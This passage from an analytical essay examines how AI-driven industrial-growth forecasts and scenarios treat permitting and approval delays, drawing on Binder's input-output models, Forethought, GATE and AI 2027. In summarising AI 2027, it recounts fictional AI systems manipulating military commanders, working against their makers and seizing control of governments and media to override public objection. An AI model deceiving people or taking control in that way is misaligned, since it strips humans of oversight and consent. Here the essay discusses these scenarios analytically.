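An adjustment cost is an even worse substitute for an approval cap. The surcharge in *GATE* depends on the percentage by which capacity grows, so it never limits the total built in a year. Under a cap, developers can bid against one another for permits, but their bids affect only who builds, not the total built. An adjustment cost can reasonably represent a single refusal, because a developer turned down by one town may find another and bear the expense of trying again, at least until the willing towns run out.

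A modeller could represent these limits directly, by capping annual construction or adding a delay between when the planner pays for a plant and when it opens. But Potlogea and Ho argue that the more bottlenecks modellers add to moderate a model's results, the more they risk "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome", so they kept the modules optional.

The risk that a modeller will choose whatever value produces a believable growth rate is greatest for frictions that nobody has measured. But permit offices and grid operators keep records, which a modeller could use to set approval times before running the simulation. A modeller who leaves approval times out is also choosing to set them to zero.

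### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a quantitative model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, AI first automates coding, then the judgement that researchers use to choose experiments, and then progress accelerates rapidly. At its release in December 2025, the model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous models had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

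These milestones measure what AI can do, so a construction permit affects them only if it delays the computers that AI researchers and AI systems use. Laws and treaties that restrain AI development itself matter much more. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the group wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast is explicitly conditional on the absence of this political delay, so a successful slowdown would not prove it wrong. By comparison, the 2023 takeoff model had a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

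The group also wants that condition not to hold. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on the group's July 2026 proposal for a deal in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would scale up slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check on them.

| Model | Frictions included | Treatment of political delay |
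|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Full Takeoff Model | Assumed pace of investment, harder research, tasks AI can't yet do, limited share of chips for one training run | No input for it; an adjustment by eye for lags in general |
| *GATE*, default | Adjustment costs, wear of equipment, harder research, tasks AI can't yet do, physical limits on computing | No approval time; users can cap training runs or tax hardware; limits on automating occupations left to a later version |
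| *GATE*, all modules on | As above, plus undervalued research, investor uncertainty and workers who can't change tasks | As above |
| AI Futures Project | Limited speed-up of research before AI fully automates coding | Latest forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |

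## Estimates from physical production: building time counted, approval time removed

Two recent estimates suggest that today's machines, buildings and power stations could produce a second set of themselves in about a year if robots and AI did all the work. Both estimates include some time for building factories, but their headline results include none for getting the building approved.

### Forethought's two quick calculations

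Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call their Forethought note on the industrial explosion rough and offer two simple calculations. One compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both figures as billions). Manufacturing therefore takes about two years to produce as much value as its plant and equipment. If it needed no workers and made only more plant and equipment, it might double in that time. Two years is a slight overestimate, because machines added in the first year would help make those added in the second. If every new machine started work at once and none wore out, the doubling time would be about 17 months.

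Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. It omits the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect this to be outweighed by automated factories being able to run day and night. Better management by AI might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their own estimates of how much AI could improve workers and firms multiply to a factor of six, but they thought six too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. Building time therefore enters this calculation only as a reason to choose a smaller factor. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

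The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on renting an existing factory. If the economy has to build new factories and recover their cost in one year instead of the usual ten, the factory's share of the price rises tenfold. The economy would also have to build factories about 50 times faster than it does now.

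Davidson and Hadshar think both problems would largely disappear if the number of robots doubled every two years instead of every five months. They then shorten the estimate again, to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost today. They trust this method less than the first.

The main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix with these calculations ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". The appendix mentions solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, which have doubled about every two years when demand was high. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

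The note mentions regulation and human choice only in passing. It says the pace of the early stage, when AI directs human workers, will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". A footnote adds that people may choose not to pursue industrial expansion beyond some point, and later passages allow that "human bottlenecks" could slow it. The note doesn't quantify any of these factors, and none of them affects its calculations.

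Leaving out approval time matters more as growth speeds up. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, and extrapolate to doubling times of days or weeks, about as fast as fruit flies or rats can multiply. They warn that any kind of capital whose cost falls more slowly could hold back the rest. An approval that takes a fixed number of months would be such a bottleneck, because producing more robots would not shorten it. If the robots were doubling every week, a one-month review would last long enough for their number to grow about 16-fold.

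### How to compute a maximum growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, does the calculation in much more detail in *The AI industrial explosion*. He replaces the single imaginary factory with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the dollars of electricity that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The projection was impressively accurate, but it was for an economy growing at an ordinary pace.

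A made-up example with one industry shows how the method gives a growth rate. Suppose a cluster of automated factories produces $100 of goods a year. It uses $45 of those goods as materials and $10 to replace worn-out equipment, leaving $45 for expansion. If the cluster needs $75 of buildings and equipment to produce that much, it can grow by 45/75, or 60%, a year.

With many industries, the same balance has to hold for each of them:

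x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials it uses, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the buildings and equipment it needs. The growth rate is g. No output goes to households or abroad. The maximum growth rate is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together, and only one mix of industries achieves it.

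Binder uses US tables for 2017 with 398 industries and adds two more, for robots and computing. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works around the clock. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130. The maximum growth rate is 0.56 a year with plants on their current shifts. It rises to 0.79, a doubling in about ten and a half months, at what the Census Bureau calls emergency utilisation. Plants then run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate at emergency utilisation falls to 0.46.

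In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Construction, the industry that needs the most permits, rises from 4.7% to 19.5%. Moving plants to emergency utilisation could also require permission, because their operating licences may limit emissions or noise at night.

Binder also ran a coarser version for 18 rich countries that left out the cost of robots. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data were unreliable, the results range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on something peculiar to American industry. But the comparison can't show whether planning law matters, because the tables measure how much capital a country uses per unit of output, not how long its firms waited to install it.

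The tables capture part of the cost of getting permission. A mining company's purchases include payments to environmental consultants and lawyers, and the value of its mine includes interest on money tied up during construction. But these costs reflect today's pace of growth, at which delays are fairly cheap.

Binder also mentions approvals in an appendix on minerals, in comments beside the estimates. Binder describes lithium as abundant but "permitting-limited", and writes that regulation is holding back deep-sea mining because the International Seabed Authority has not finished its rules. Yet lithium has one of the smallest cost increases in the appendix. In an economy ten times the size of today's, each tonne would need only 1.3 times as much mining capital. The estimate depends on the quality of the remaining ore, so a ten-year wait for a mining permit would not change it.

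### What building time does to the growth rate

Waiting ties up capital, and the cost of doing so rises with how fast the economy could otherwise grow. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the effective cost of a structure, but in an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.49 a year, the same wait multiplies that cost by about 2.7.

*The AI industrial explosion* accounts for lags by multiplying the cost of each capital good by e^(gτ), where g is the growth rate and τ is the good's lag in years. A longer lag lowers the growth rate, and slower growth reduces how much the lag adds to the cost, so Binder repeats the calculation until the growth rate and costs are consistent. The table gives the resulting growth rates at emergency utilisation, with separate lags for structures and everything else.

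| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3-month structure lag | 6-month structure lag | 1-year structure lag | 2-year structure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even in the slowest case in the table, the economy doubles in 18 months. Equipment lags slow growth about as much as structure lags of the same length, because the two kinds of capital have roughly equal weight in the fastest-growing mix. The first few months of delay slow growth the most per month. Three months of structure lag reduce the growth rate by 0.06, while the twelve additional months from one year to two reduce it by only 0.11.

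These lags are shorter than the building times they represent. Builders commit materials gradually, so if a factory takes six months to build, the foundations sit unused for six months but the last machines hardly sit unused at all. On average, capital sits idle for about half the building time, so the two-year column describes structures that take about four years to build. This halving doesn't apply to a finished plant waiting for a grid connection, because all of its capital sits idle for the whole period.

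Most factories take one to two years to build, and the fastest take about six months, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut this to three to six months. The summary of results uses more cautious figures, with an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which is equivalent to about a year of building. With those lags and higher costs for mining and energy, the maximum growth rate at emergency utilisation is 0.59 per year, a doubling every 14 months.

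People also consume part of what they produce. A standard model of how households choose between consuming now and consuming more later lowers the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32, or a doubling every 2.2 years. This is not far above the threshold for explosive growth, a continuous rate of 0.26. If plants kept to their current shifts, the same adjustments would give a rate of 0.23, slightly below the threshold. Binder expects automated plants to run much more than that, and leaves out all technological progress beyond automation. Still, accounting for consumption leaves much less room for additional delays than the headline rate of 0.79 suggests.

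### Starting from today's economy

An economy can't reach its maximum growth rate at once, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines and metals. In the second part of the series, Binder imagines a planner who redirects investment as fast as possible while keeping household consumption at its current level. The planner may leave any industry idle and can build without anyone's agreement. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy and power stations require a lot of capital.

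The table gives the years until utilities double their output at emergency utilisation. The lag is the average for all capital.

| Limit on the share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers an average lag of about four to six months realistic. With that lag, electricity generation would first double in around four years, and Binder expects it to double again in another two. By then the economy makes far more machinery, and growth approaches the maximum rate.

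A lag postpones growth more here than it does in steady growth. A one-year lag postpones the first doubling by about three years, because the economy expands in rounds and each round has its own lag. A new power station may need turbines from a factory that the economy must build first, and that factory needs machine tools from another one. With 30% of output saved and a one-year lag, utilities take more than ten years to quadruple their output.

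Binder doubts the timeline could be much longer without very long construction lags or very low saving. But approvals could easily cause such lags, especially for power stations and transmission lines, which have to expand early. Binder acknowledges that construction might take longer at first, while builders are still learning to use the robots, and that investors might initially hesitate. On the other hand, some of the shift towards automated industry will probably have happened before full automation arrives.

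The build-out would also begin at a politically awkward time. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. Towns would therefore be deciding whether to allow the first wave of robot factories before the boom had made anything cheaper.

In comments on *The AI industrial explosion*, one reader agreed that an industrial explosion would probably still be fairly fast, but doubted that more spending could quickly expand computer chip production, which is complex and has long lead times. Another suggested that the difficulty might be confined to the most advanced chips, which depend on specialized lithography machines. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chip-making is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger sector can compensate for longer lead times. He added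 that the tables merge chips with a broader industry, which might hide a bottleneck.

If chip plants take three years to build, a steadily growing economy can keep more of them under construction so that enough open each year. This works less well at the start, because none will open for the first three years, however many the economy begins. Permit delays work the same way until applications exceed the number regulators can approve each year. Beyond that, more applications only lengthen the queue.

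### The case with no regulatory time

In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster growth could be if firms redesigned production for cheap robot labour. Each industry has its own lag, based on data on how long construction and manufacturing take. For the economy after AGI, Binder sets all regulatory and administrative time to zero and cuts physical durations to the shortest yet demonstrated. The remaining delays have physical causes, such as the time concrete takes to harden or a new chip plant takes to reduce its defect rate.

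With those compressed lags and today's production methods, the maximum growth rate is 0.68 a year, so output doubles in about a year. The earlier table gives 0.57 to 0.66 for structures that take one to two years to build, with equipment lags of five weeks to three months. On roughly comparable terms, building at record speed therefore raises growth only modestly. This makes it important that the estimate leaves out regulatory time, because approvals can take longer than construction.

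Setting approval time to zero is reasonable when calculating the maximum that machines and materials allow, but it is a poor forecast of what AGI would do. AI could write a permit application in minutes and help an agency check it, but shortening a legally required public comment period or the time a court takes to decide a lawsuit would take a political decision. Binder often describes the estimates as conservative. That is fair with respect to technology, since they assume hardly any new inventions, but their assumption that approval takes no time is as optimistic as possible.

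Binder also leaves out order backlogs. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, and Binder counts only that time, although customers wait years because manufacturers have long queues. This is sound for goods that the economy can learn to produce in greater numbers, since the queue for transformers should shrink as more factories make them. Queues at permit offices and grid operators don't shrink this way, because new factories add applications without adding staff to process them.

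Several ways to speed up production would conflict with regulations. Binder finds that American industry used to need less capital per unit of output because it used more workers, and that cheap robot labour could make the old methods attractive again. When the model can choose among the production methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, it selects methods from the earliest years for many heavy industrial goods. The methods of 1947 and 1963 predate the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972. Some of the capital that later plants needed was probably pollution control equipment, so returning to the old methods might require changing the law.

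Another gain comes from cheaper buildings and machines that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a factory that lasts 30 years is wasteful because the economy will be vastly larger for almost all of the factory's life. Structures account for about half of the improvement from this change. If every replacement needs a new permit, though, firms that rebuild their factories more often will also need permits more often. Binder lets a legal rule limit this kind of redesign in at least one case, listing safety certification among the reasons aircraft can't become much cheaper and flimsier. The model therefore includes that rule's limit on what firms may build but leaves out approval time.

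Binder's central estimate with these changes is a maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. A formula for a single-industry economy shows that once a lag is as long as the doubling time, the lag largely determines how fast the economy can grow, and more productive machines add little. So the faster Binder's modeled economy grows, the more its growth rate depends on the absence of regulatory delays.

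### "Heavy regulation" and the odds of an industrial explosion

The summary of Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder makes a stronger claim, that output would double roughly every year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation", but it does not define heavy regulation. The lag table is one way to test this. Doubling every year requires a growth rate of 0.69. With no equipment lag, growth still reaches that rate when the structure lag is three months, and comes very close when it is six. If heavy regulation means an average wait of two years for every structure, output doubles in about 17 months, which one might still call roughly annual. But if it means a cap on approvals, a ban in some places or a long series of refusals, the table can't support the claim, because it assumes that every building eventually opens.

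Binder's own essay is more careful. It claims only that regulation would slow deployment without stopping it everywhere, and it doesn't estimate the size of the slowdown. Its estimate that an economy with delays would double in well under two years includes construction lags but no regulatory ones. Binder's claims about regulation are therefore compatible with a doubling time of either one year or five.

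Vasco Grilo, the forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview, found "very little" in Binder's work about the likelihood of an industrial explosion. He was right to distinguish that likelihood from the maximum growth rate. The maximum rate depends on machines and materials, while the likelihood also depends on how much people save, what they allow, and whether full automation happens.

Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* places Binder's research on energy after AGI in a tradition called exploratory engineering, which works out what physics would allow before anyone is ready to build it. In one of its examples, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg use an old design for self-copying space probes to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the reachable universe. Such a calculation can show that a plan is physically possible, but it doesn't estimate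 whether anyone will carry it out.

Grilo's "very little" may go slightly too far, because ruling out an obstacle changes the odds. Readers who doubted an industrial explosion because copper would run out, or because factories take two years to build, should find it more likely after reading Binder, but those who doubted it because of planning hearings and lawsuits have no reason to change their minds.

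## Written scenarios and special economic zones for robot factories

Some forecasters write scenarios instead of equations. A scenario follows countries and companies month by month, so the writers have to decide who allows the robot factories, and readers can see where they skipped the question. Two of the best-known scenarios use special economic zones, which are areas where a state applies lighter or different rules to attract industry or speed it up.

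### Zones as a military measure

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In late 2027, researchers warn that OpenBrain's best AI system may be working against its makers, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the system, and in the "slowdown" ending, it goes back to more transparent systems. Both endings have special economic zones for robot factories by the middle of 2028.

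In the race ending of AI 2027, a superintelligent system called Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments then create networks of zones where "AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived". Investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers build the factories under the AI's instructions. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The zone economy would double in about a year on its own, but it grows faster because it can also buy from the ordinary economy.

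In the slowdown ending, both countries announce their zones in February 2028 and have them running by May. OpenBrain starts by buying and converting car factories. A tenth of American car plants might make 100,000 robots a month, and the projection for mid-year is a million, counting vehicles and assembly equipment as well as humanoids. Robot production is therefore about six months ahead of where it is in the race ending.

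Kokotajlo and colleagues don't name any rule that either government suspends, so the red tape could be zoning, environmental review, labour law or all of these. They also don't say whether Congress, the president or the states create the American zones, although 2028 is an election year and most voters in the slowdown ending want AI to stop. Nobody in either ending sues over a zone or votes one down.

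In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down OpenBrain's American rivals. A footnote explains that this is possible partly because the rivals' leaders agree not to sue, but the scenario does not explain why people living beside the new factories don't sue. In the race ending, new medicines still go through the Food and Drug Administration, at a speed that is unprecedented "but still excruciatingly slow".

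Kokotajlo and colleagues cite Davidson's 2021 report and an Epoch AI review for the doubling time, and say they basically agree with Forethought's account of the industrial explosion. Those estimates leave out approval time. The scenario addresses approval through special economic zones, but it assumes that governments create them.

They compare this to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. They imagine a conversion about five times as fast, because a million superintelligent systems would manage it. The comparison is reasonable for existing factories, which already have sites, permits and power connections, but much less useful for the new mines and power stations that a growing robot economy needs later.

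### What happens when the zones are full

By late 2029 in the race ending, the zones are overcrowded with robots and factories, and governments around the world create more. Creating them is "not a hard sell", because early investors have become trillionaires. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the new zones and large parts of the ocean, and it needs land where people live. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that people would have resisted this earlier because the factories pollute. But the AI now controls governments and the media, so it easily gets permission.

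The story therefore attributes the missing approvals to rivalry in 2028, to wealth in 2029, and in 2030 to people's loss of the political freedom to refuse. This last explanation implies that people would object to unlimited factory building if they still could, so the story gives more weight to consent lag than most growth models do.

The pace is also hard to reconcile with the figures. According to an appendix, growth in the story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would shorten a 20-year doubling time to seven to eight months. A million robots a month at the end of 2028 would then become about four million a month by early 2030. Factories would make about 30 million robots over those 15 months, a third of the world's annual car production. That many robots and their factories would hardly fill large parts of the ocean. The story seems to need doubling times of weeks by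 then, which the appendix describes as possible.

### A scenario in which approvals slow one country

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* alone over three Sundays. This scenario has no special zones. The United States struggles to expand its power supply, partly because of 2025 policies against solar and wind. It could have approved hundreds of thousands of acres of solar farms in its southern states, but it gets only a small supply of overpriced Chinese panels. Gas turbines take two to three years to arrive. In 2028, American AI companies build more computing capacity abroad than at home.

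The government does cut red tape for AI companies in other areas, though Dean doesn't specify which. By early 2032 the United States has 40 million robots and China has 200 million. In one of the two endings, China also overtakes the United States in AI chip production and wins the race to superintelligence. Delay is only one reason, since Chinese robots and chips are also much cheaper to make. Still, in this story, obstacles to building at home can affect which country wins.

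Two readers disagreed about how much electricity should matter. One calculated that solar panels and batteries for a one-kilowatt AI chip would cost about $4,100, compared with $20,000 for the chip, and concluded that any country could afford them. The other accepted the arithmetic but replied that electricity could still be scarce, because the United States often refuses to let people build power plants where they are needed in a reasonable time.

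Once China has superintelligence, no official or resident in Dean's story has to approve a site. In late 2035 Chinese leaders give the superintelligence control of nearly a billion robots, and the robot economy starts to double every month, a rate that would make it grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Dean doesn't describe the government overriding objections, though an authoritarian government might well do so.

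### Zones that restrict growth

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, uses zones for the opposite purpose. This July 2026 proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China is a recommendation, not a forecast. The two countries would delay superintelligence until 2040 and confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones, where each could monitor the other.

According to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, the countries also cap robots and computing. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, and demand is high enough that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, nearly seven times the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a robot body. The review quotes a growth limit of fourfold a year, while *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, gives one doubling a year. In both versions the cap rises by a percentage, so growth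 stays exponential.

American output in Plan A also keeps growing very fast, by slightly over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. That is a continuous rate of 0.59, which happens to equal the maximum that Binder calculated with cautious construction lags and all output reinvested. Plan A's economy reaches this rate under heavy restrictions and while paying every citizen a dividend, perhaps because its technology is better than Binder assumes. According to the review, annual growth of 30% to 60% is more likely, and real restrictions will probably be weaker than the plan's.

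The dividend could help secure public consent. If the American government sold all 80 million permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per person. According to the review, the dividend would be $45,000 in 2032 and would reduce some political risks, but the robot cap would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would probably reject a limit based on the number of robots each country already has.

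Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, counts it as a bonus in *Introducing Plan A* that zones would keep a 200-storey assembly plant out of "your personal backyard". That is true for most people, but people near a zone would live beside far more industry than any town accepts today.

| Scenario | Use of zones | Ordinary approvals | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Both countries create them in 2028 to arm faster | Waived inside zones; the rules are not named | Doubles in about a year, then faster |
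| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Both countries announce them in February 2028 | As above | A million robots a month projected by mid-2028 |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | None | Energy policy slows the United States; permits in China not mentioned | Doubles monthly in China in late 2035 |
| *AI 2040* | AI-driven industry may operate only inside them | Replaced by monitoring and tradable robot permits | Output grows by just over 80% a year |

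### The record of real zones

UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, counted nearly 5,400 special economic zones across 147 economies in its *World Investment Report 2019*. Most offer lower taxes, duty-free imports and simpler paperwork.

Shenzhen, which China opened as a zone in 1980, is the most famous success. By official figures, its output grew by an average of 20.7% a year until 2019, doubling every 3.7 years. That is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, even though Shenzhen started from a tiny base and drew in millions of workers and a great deal of foreign capital. Human labour limited its growth in ways that robots might not, so an automated zone might grow faster. Still, no large zone has shown that lighter rules can sustain the growth these scenarios describe.

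China opened three other zones in the same year with broadly similar privileges. According to Douglas Zeng's *Building Engines for Growth and Competitiveness in China* (2010), a World Bank study, Shenzhen grew by 58% a year from 1980 to 1984, Zhuhai by 32%, Xiamen by 13% and Shantou by 9%, while the whole country grew by about 10%. Since the rules were similar, most of the difference must have come from something else, and Shenzhen had the great advantage of bordering Hong Kong.

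Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) used the brightness of lights at night to estimate growth in 346 zones in 22 countries. It found that zones struggled to sustain growth, and that larger zones and those near big markets tended to do better. Robot factories would need fewer local workers than the firms in these zones, but would still need customers, suppliers, electricity and transport.

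Creating a zone can itself provoke opposition. In 2007 the Indian state of West Bengal planned a zone for chemical plants at Nandigram. Villagers who feared losing their land blocked the roads, police killed at least 14 people, and the state gave up the site. The state was willing to relax its rules for the chemical companies, but it still needed land that other people occupied.

### Tesla's factory in Shanghai

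Tesla's Shanghai car factory is often cited as an example of what a willing government can achieve. Tesla says it finished the plant 168 working days after getting permits. That is about eight months, slightly longer than the six months Binder uses for the fastest factories, and it excludes approval time.

Tesla signed its agreement with the Shanghai government in July 2018, started construction in January 2019, and delivered the first cars to customers at the end of that December, so the full project took about 17 months. This is still extremely fast for a large car factory. China had also just changed its national rules to let a foreign company own an electric car factory without a Chinese partner, and state-owned banks lent Tesla money to build. Few projects get that much government attention, and officials could not give it to thousands of factories a year without many more staff or much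 more automation.

Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same factory to estimate how fast a robot economy could copy itself. It makes about 750,000 two-ton cars a year, or 1.5 million tons. They compare its floor area with the Empire State Building's and conclude that it probably weighs well under a million tons. It therefore produces its own weight in less than eight months.

The comparison gives a rough sense of scale, but it covers only the last stage of production, because the factory buys its steel, aluminium and many of its parts. An economy that reproduces itself also has to copy the mines, smelters, power stations and parts makers, which would need their own approvals. Shanghai could speed up the assembly plant without approving any new iron mines, because existing mines could supply one more car factory.

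### Federal land and deregulated cities in the United States

American proposals for special areas have mostly concerned federal land. In 2023 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, proposed a contest to charter up to ten new "freedom cities" there. In 2025 supporters drafted legislation for cities with lighter regulation. Such cities need a law because a president cannot exempt a city from acts of Congress by decree.

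Plans for data centres have gone further. In January 2025 the Biden administration ordered agencies to find federal sites for them. The Trump administration replaced that order in July with one that tells agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and use exemptions from environmental review where the law allows. The Department of Energy then chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. These sites are much closer to existing practice than the zones in *AI 2027*. They are for computing and power, and federal pollution laws still apply.

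Using federal land can free a project from much local zoning, but leasing the land is a federal decision, so it can require an environmental review that a private site might avoid. An exemption from that review is therefore more useful on federal land, though a court challenge to the exemption could also delay the project.

Congress can grant very broad waivers. The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets the homeland security secretary waive any law that would slow the construction of barriers at the border, and it limits lawsuits to constitutional claims. Secretaries have used it to set aside dozens of environmental and land laws. But the Constitution still required the government to compensate landowners, so it had to buy or condemn private land in Texas, which took years for some parcels.

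### What lies outside a zone

A special economic zone can suspend zoning rules, shorten reviews and let factories run all night, and it can block most lawsuits if the legislature agrees. But these exemptions apply only inside its border. A transmission line to the zone crosses other people's land, a port or railway that serves it may need to expand, and mines have to be where the ore is. Another state or country may object to the zone's smoke and wastewater, and foreign suppliers follow their own governments' rules.

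A developer can avoid some of these problems through its choice of site. In *AI 2027*, China puts its main AI data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, so it doesn't need a long new power line. This works until the zone needs more electricity than the station can supply.

Small zones can also rely on existing mines and mills for a while. Suppose a zone begins by using 1% of a country's steel and doubles its use every year, while national production grows by 3%. The zone would need all the country's steel after about seven years, or about three and a half if it began with 10%. After that, it can grow only as fast as steel production, however quickly officials approve factories there.

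Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipate this shortage. They expect the robot economy to make mining equipment and solar panels before it outgrows what the human economy can supply. They also mention robots that strip-mine the seabed. This would address the lack of machines, but the new mines would still need permission to operate, through either their own zones or ordinary permits.

A zone that included everything would be enormous. Construction, machinery and metals make up about 43% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, so the zone would have to hold heavy industry and its power supply as well as robot assembly lines. The land needed to generate electricity gives a rough minimum for its size. The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, and a square kilometre of solar farm generates about 0.1 terawatt-hours a year. Matching American generation with solar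 power would take about 44,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Denmark and more than 130 times the size of Shenzhen's original zone.

The American government owns about 2.6 million square kilometres of land, so it could find the space. But much of that land is remote, dry or protected, and five doublings would raise the requirement to 1.4 million square kilometres, over half of the total. Nuclear or gas power would need much less land but would require fuel from outside the zone. Creating a zone of 1.4 million square kilometres would be more like changing the law for a large part of the country than approving an industrial park, and would probably meet the same opposition as such a change.

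### How much a story can tell about likelihood

A detailed scenario can show that its events fit together. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* are at least a coherent explanation of how robot factories could get approved, since a government that fears losing a war has a motive to waive its rules. Writing out the scenario also reveals steps that a growth rate doesn't show, such as the need for more land in 2029.

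The events in a story can fit together without being likely. If a story depends on ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Dean published the writing instructions used at an early workshop for *AI 2027*, which call for a story that seems at least as likely as any other equally detailed one. A story can meet that standard and still be very improbable, because there are so many other possible stories.

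Special economic zones appear in both endings of *AI 2027*, but this is weak evidence that they would be created, because the same people wrote both endings and both assume a race with China. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast is much less grounded after 2026 and think AI progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. They give no separate probability for the zones, but for Plan A, the summary reports that the authors put the chance of it or something similar at 5% to 20%.

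Scenario writers could make the zones easier to judge by naming the law that creates them, the approvals it suspends and the people likely to sue.

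## Measured durations: permits, grid connections and lawsuits

Large projects take time to approve, build and equip, and published figures often mix the three. Approval can come before construction or overlap with it. Building time runs from the start of construction to first output. An equipment queue is the wait between ordering a machine and receiving it. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited about two and a half years for a large power transformer.

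According to Bloomberg Government's *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds* (2026), American clean power projects totalling 59 gigawatts were an average of 19 months late. The trade group blamed slow grid connections, supply shortages and regulation, without separating their effects. A combined figure like this is of little use in a growth model, because automated factories could relieve a parts shortage but wouldn't speed up permits.

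### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or permit them. Bagley (2026) points out in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* that the law doesn't require agencies to reduce any harm they find. A minor detail can bring a private factory under the law. For example, filling part of a wetland requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and that permit triggers a review.

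In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 32,000 energy-related environmental reviews and found that 91% were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. Many of these covered research grants or administrative tasks rather than construction. For low-carbon energy, the median was 421 days for a standard environmental assessment, the middle level of review, and 1,087 days for a standard environmental impact statement, the most demanding level.

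The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 federal impact statements. The median time from the official notice that starts a review to the final statement was 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Over the whole period, 28% took two years or less, and 15 took 13 to 14 years.

*Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow 2025) gives a much higher figure, an average of over four years. A few very slow reviews raise the mean far above the median, and some studies measure up to the agency's decision, which typically comes about three months after the final statement. For 2021 to 2024, the Council's median time to a decision was 2.5 years and its mean 3.8 years. The median better describes a typical project, but the number of reviews in progress depends on the mean. If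 agencies start 100 reviews a year and the mean is 3.8 years, about 380 will be in progress at any time.

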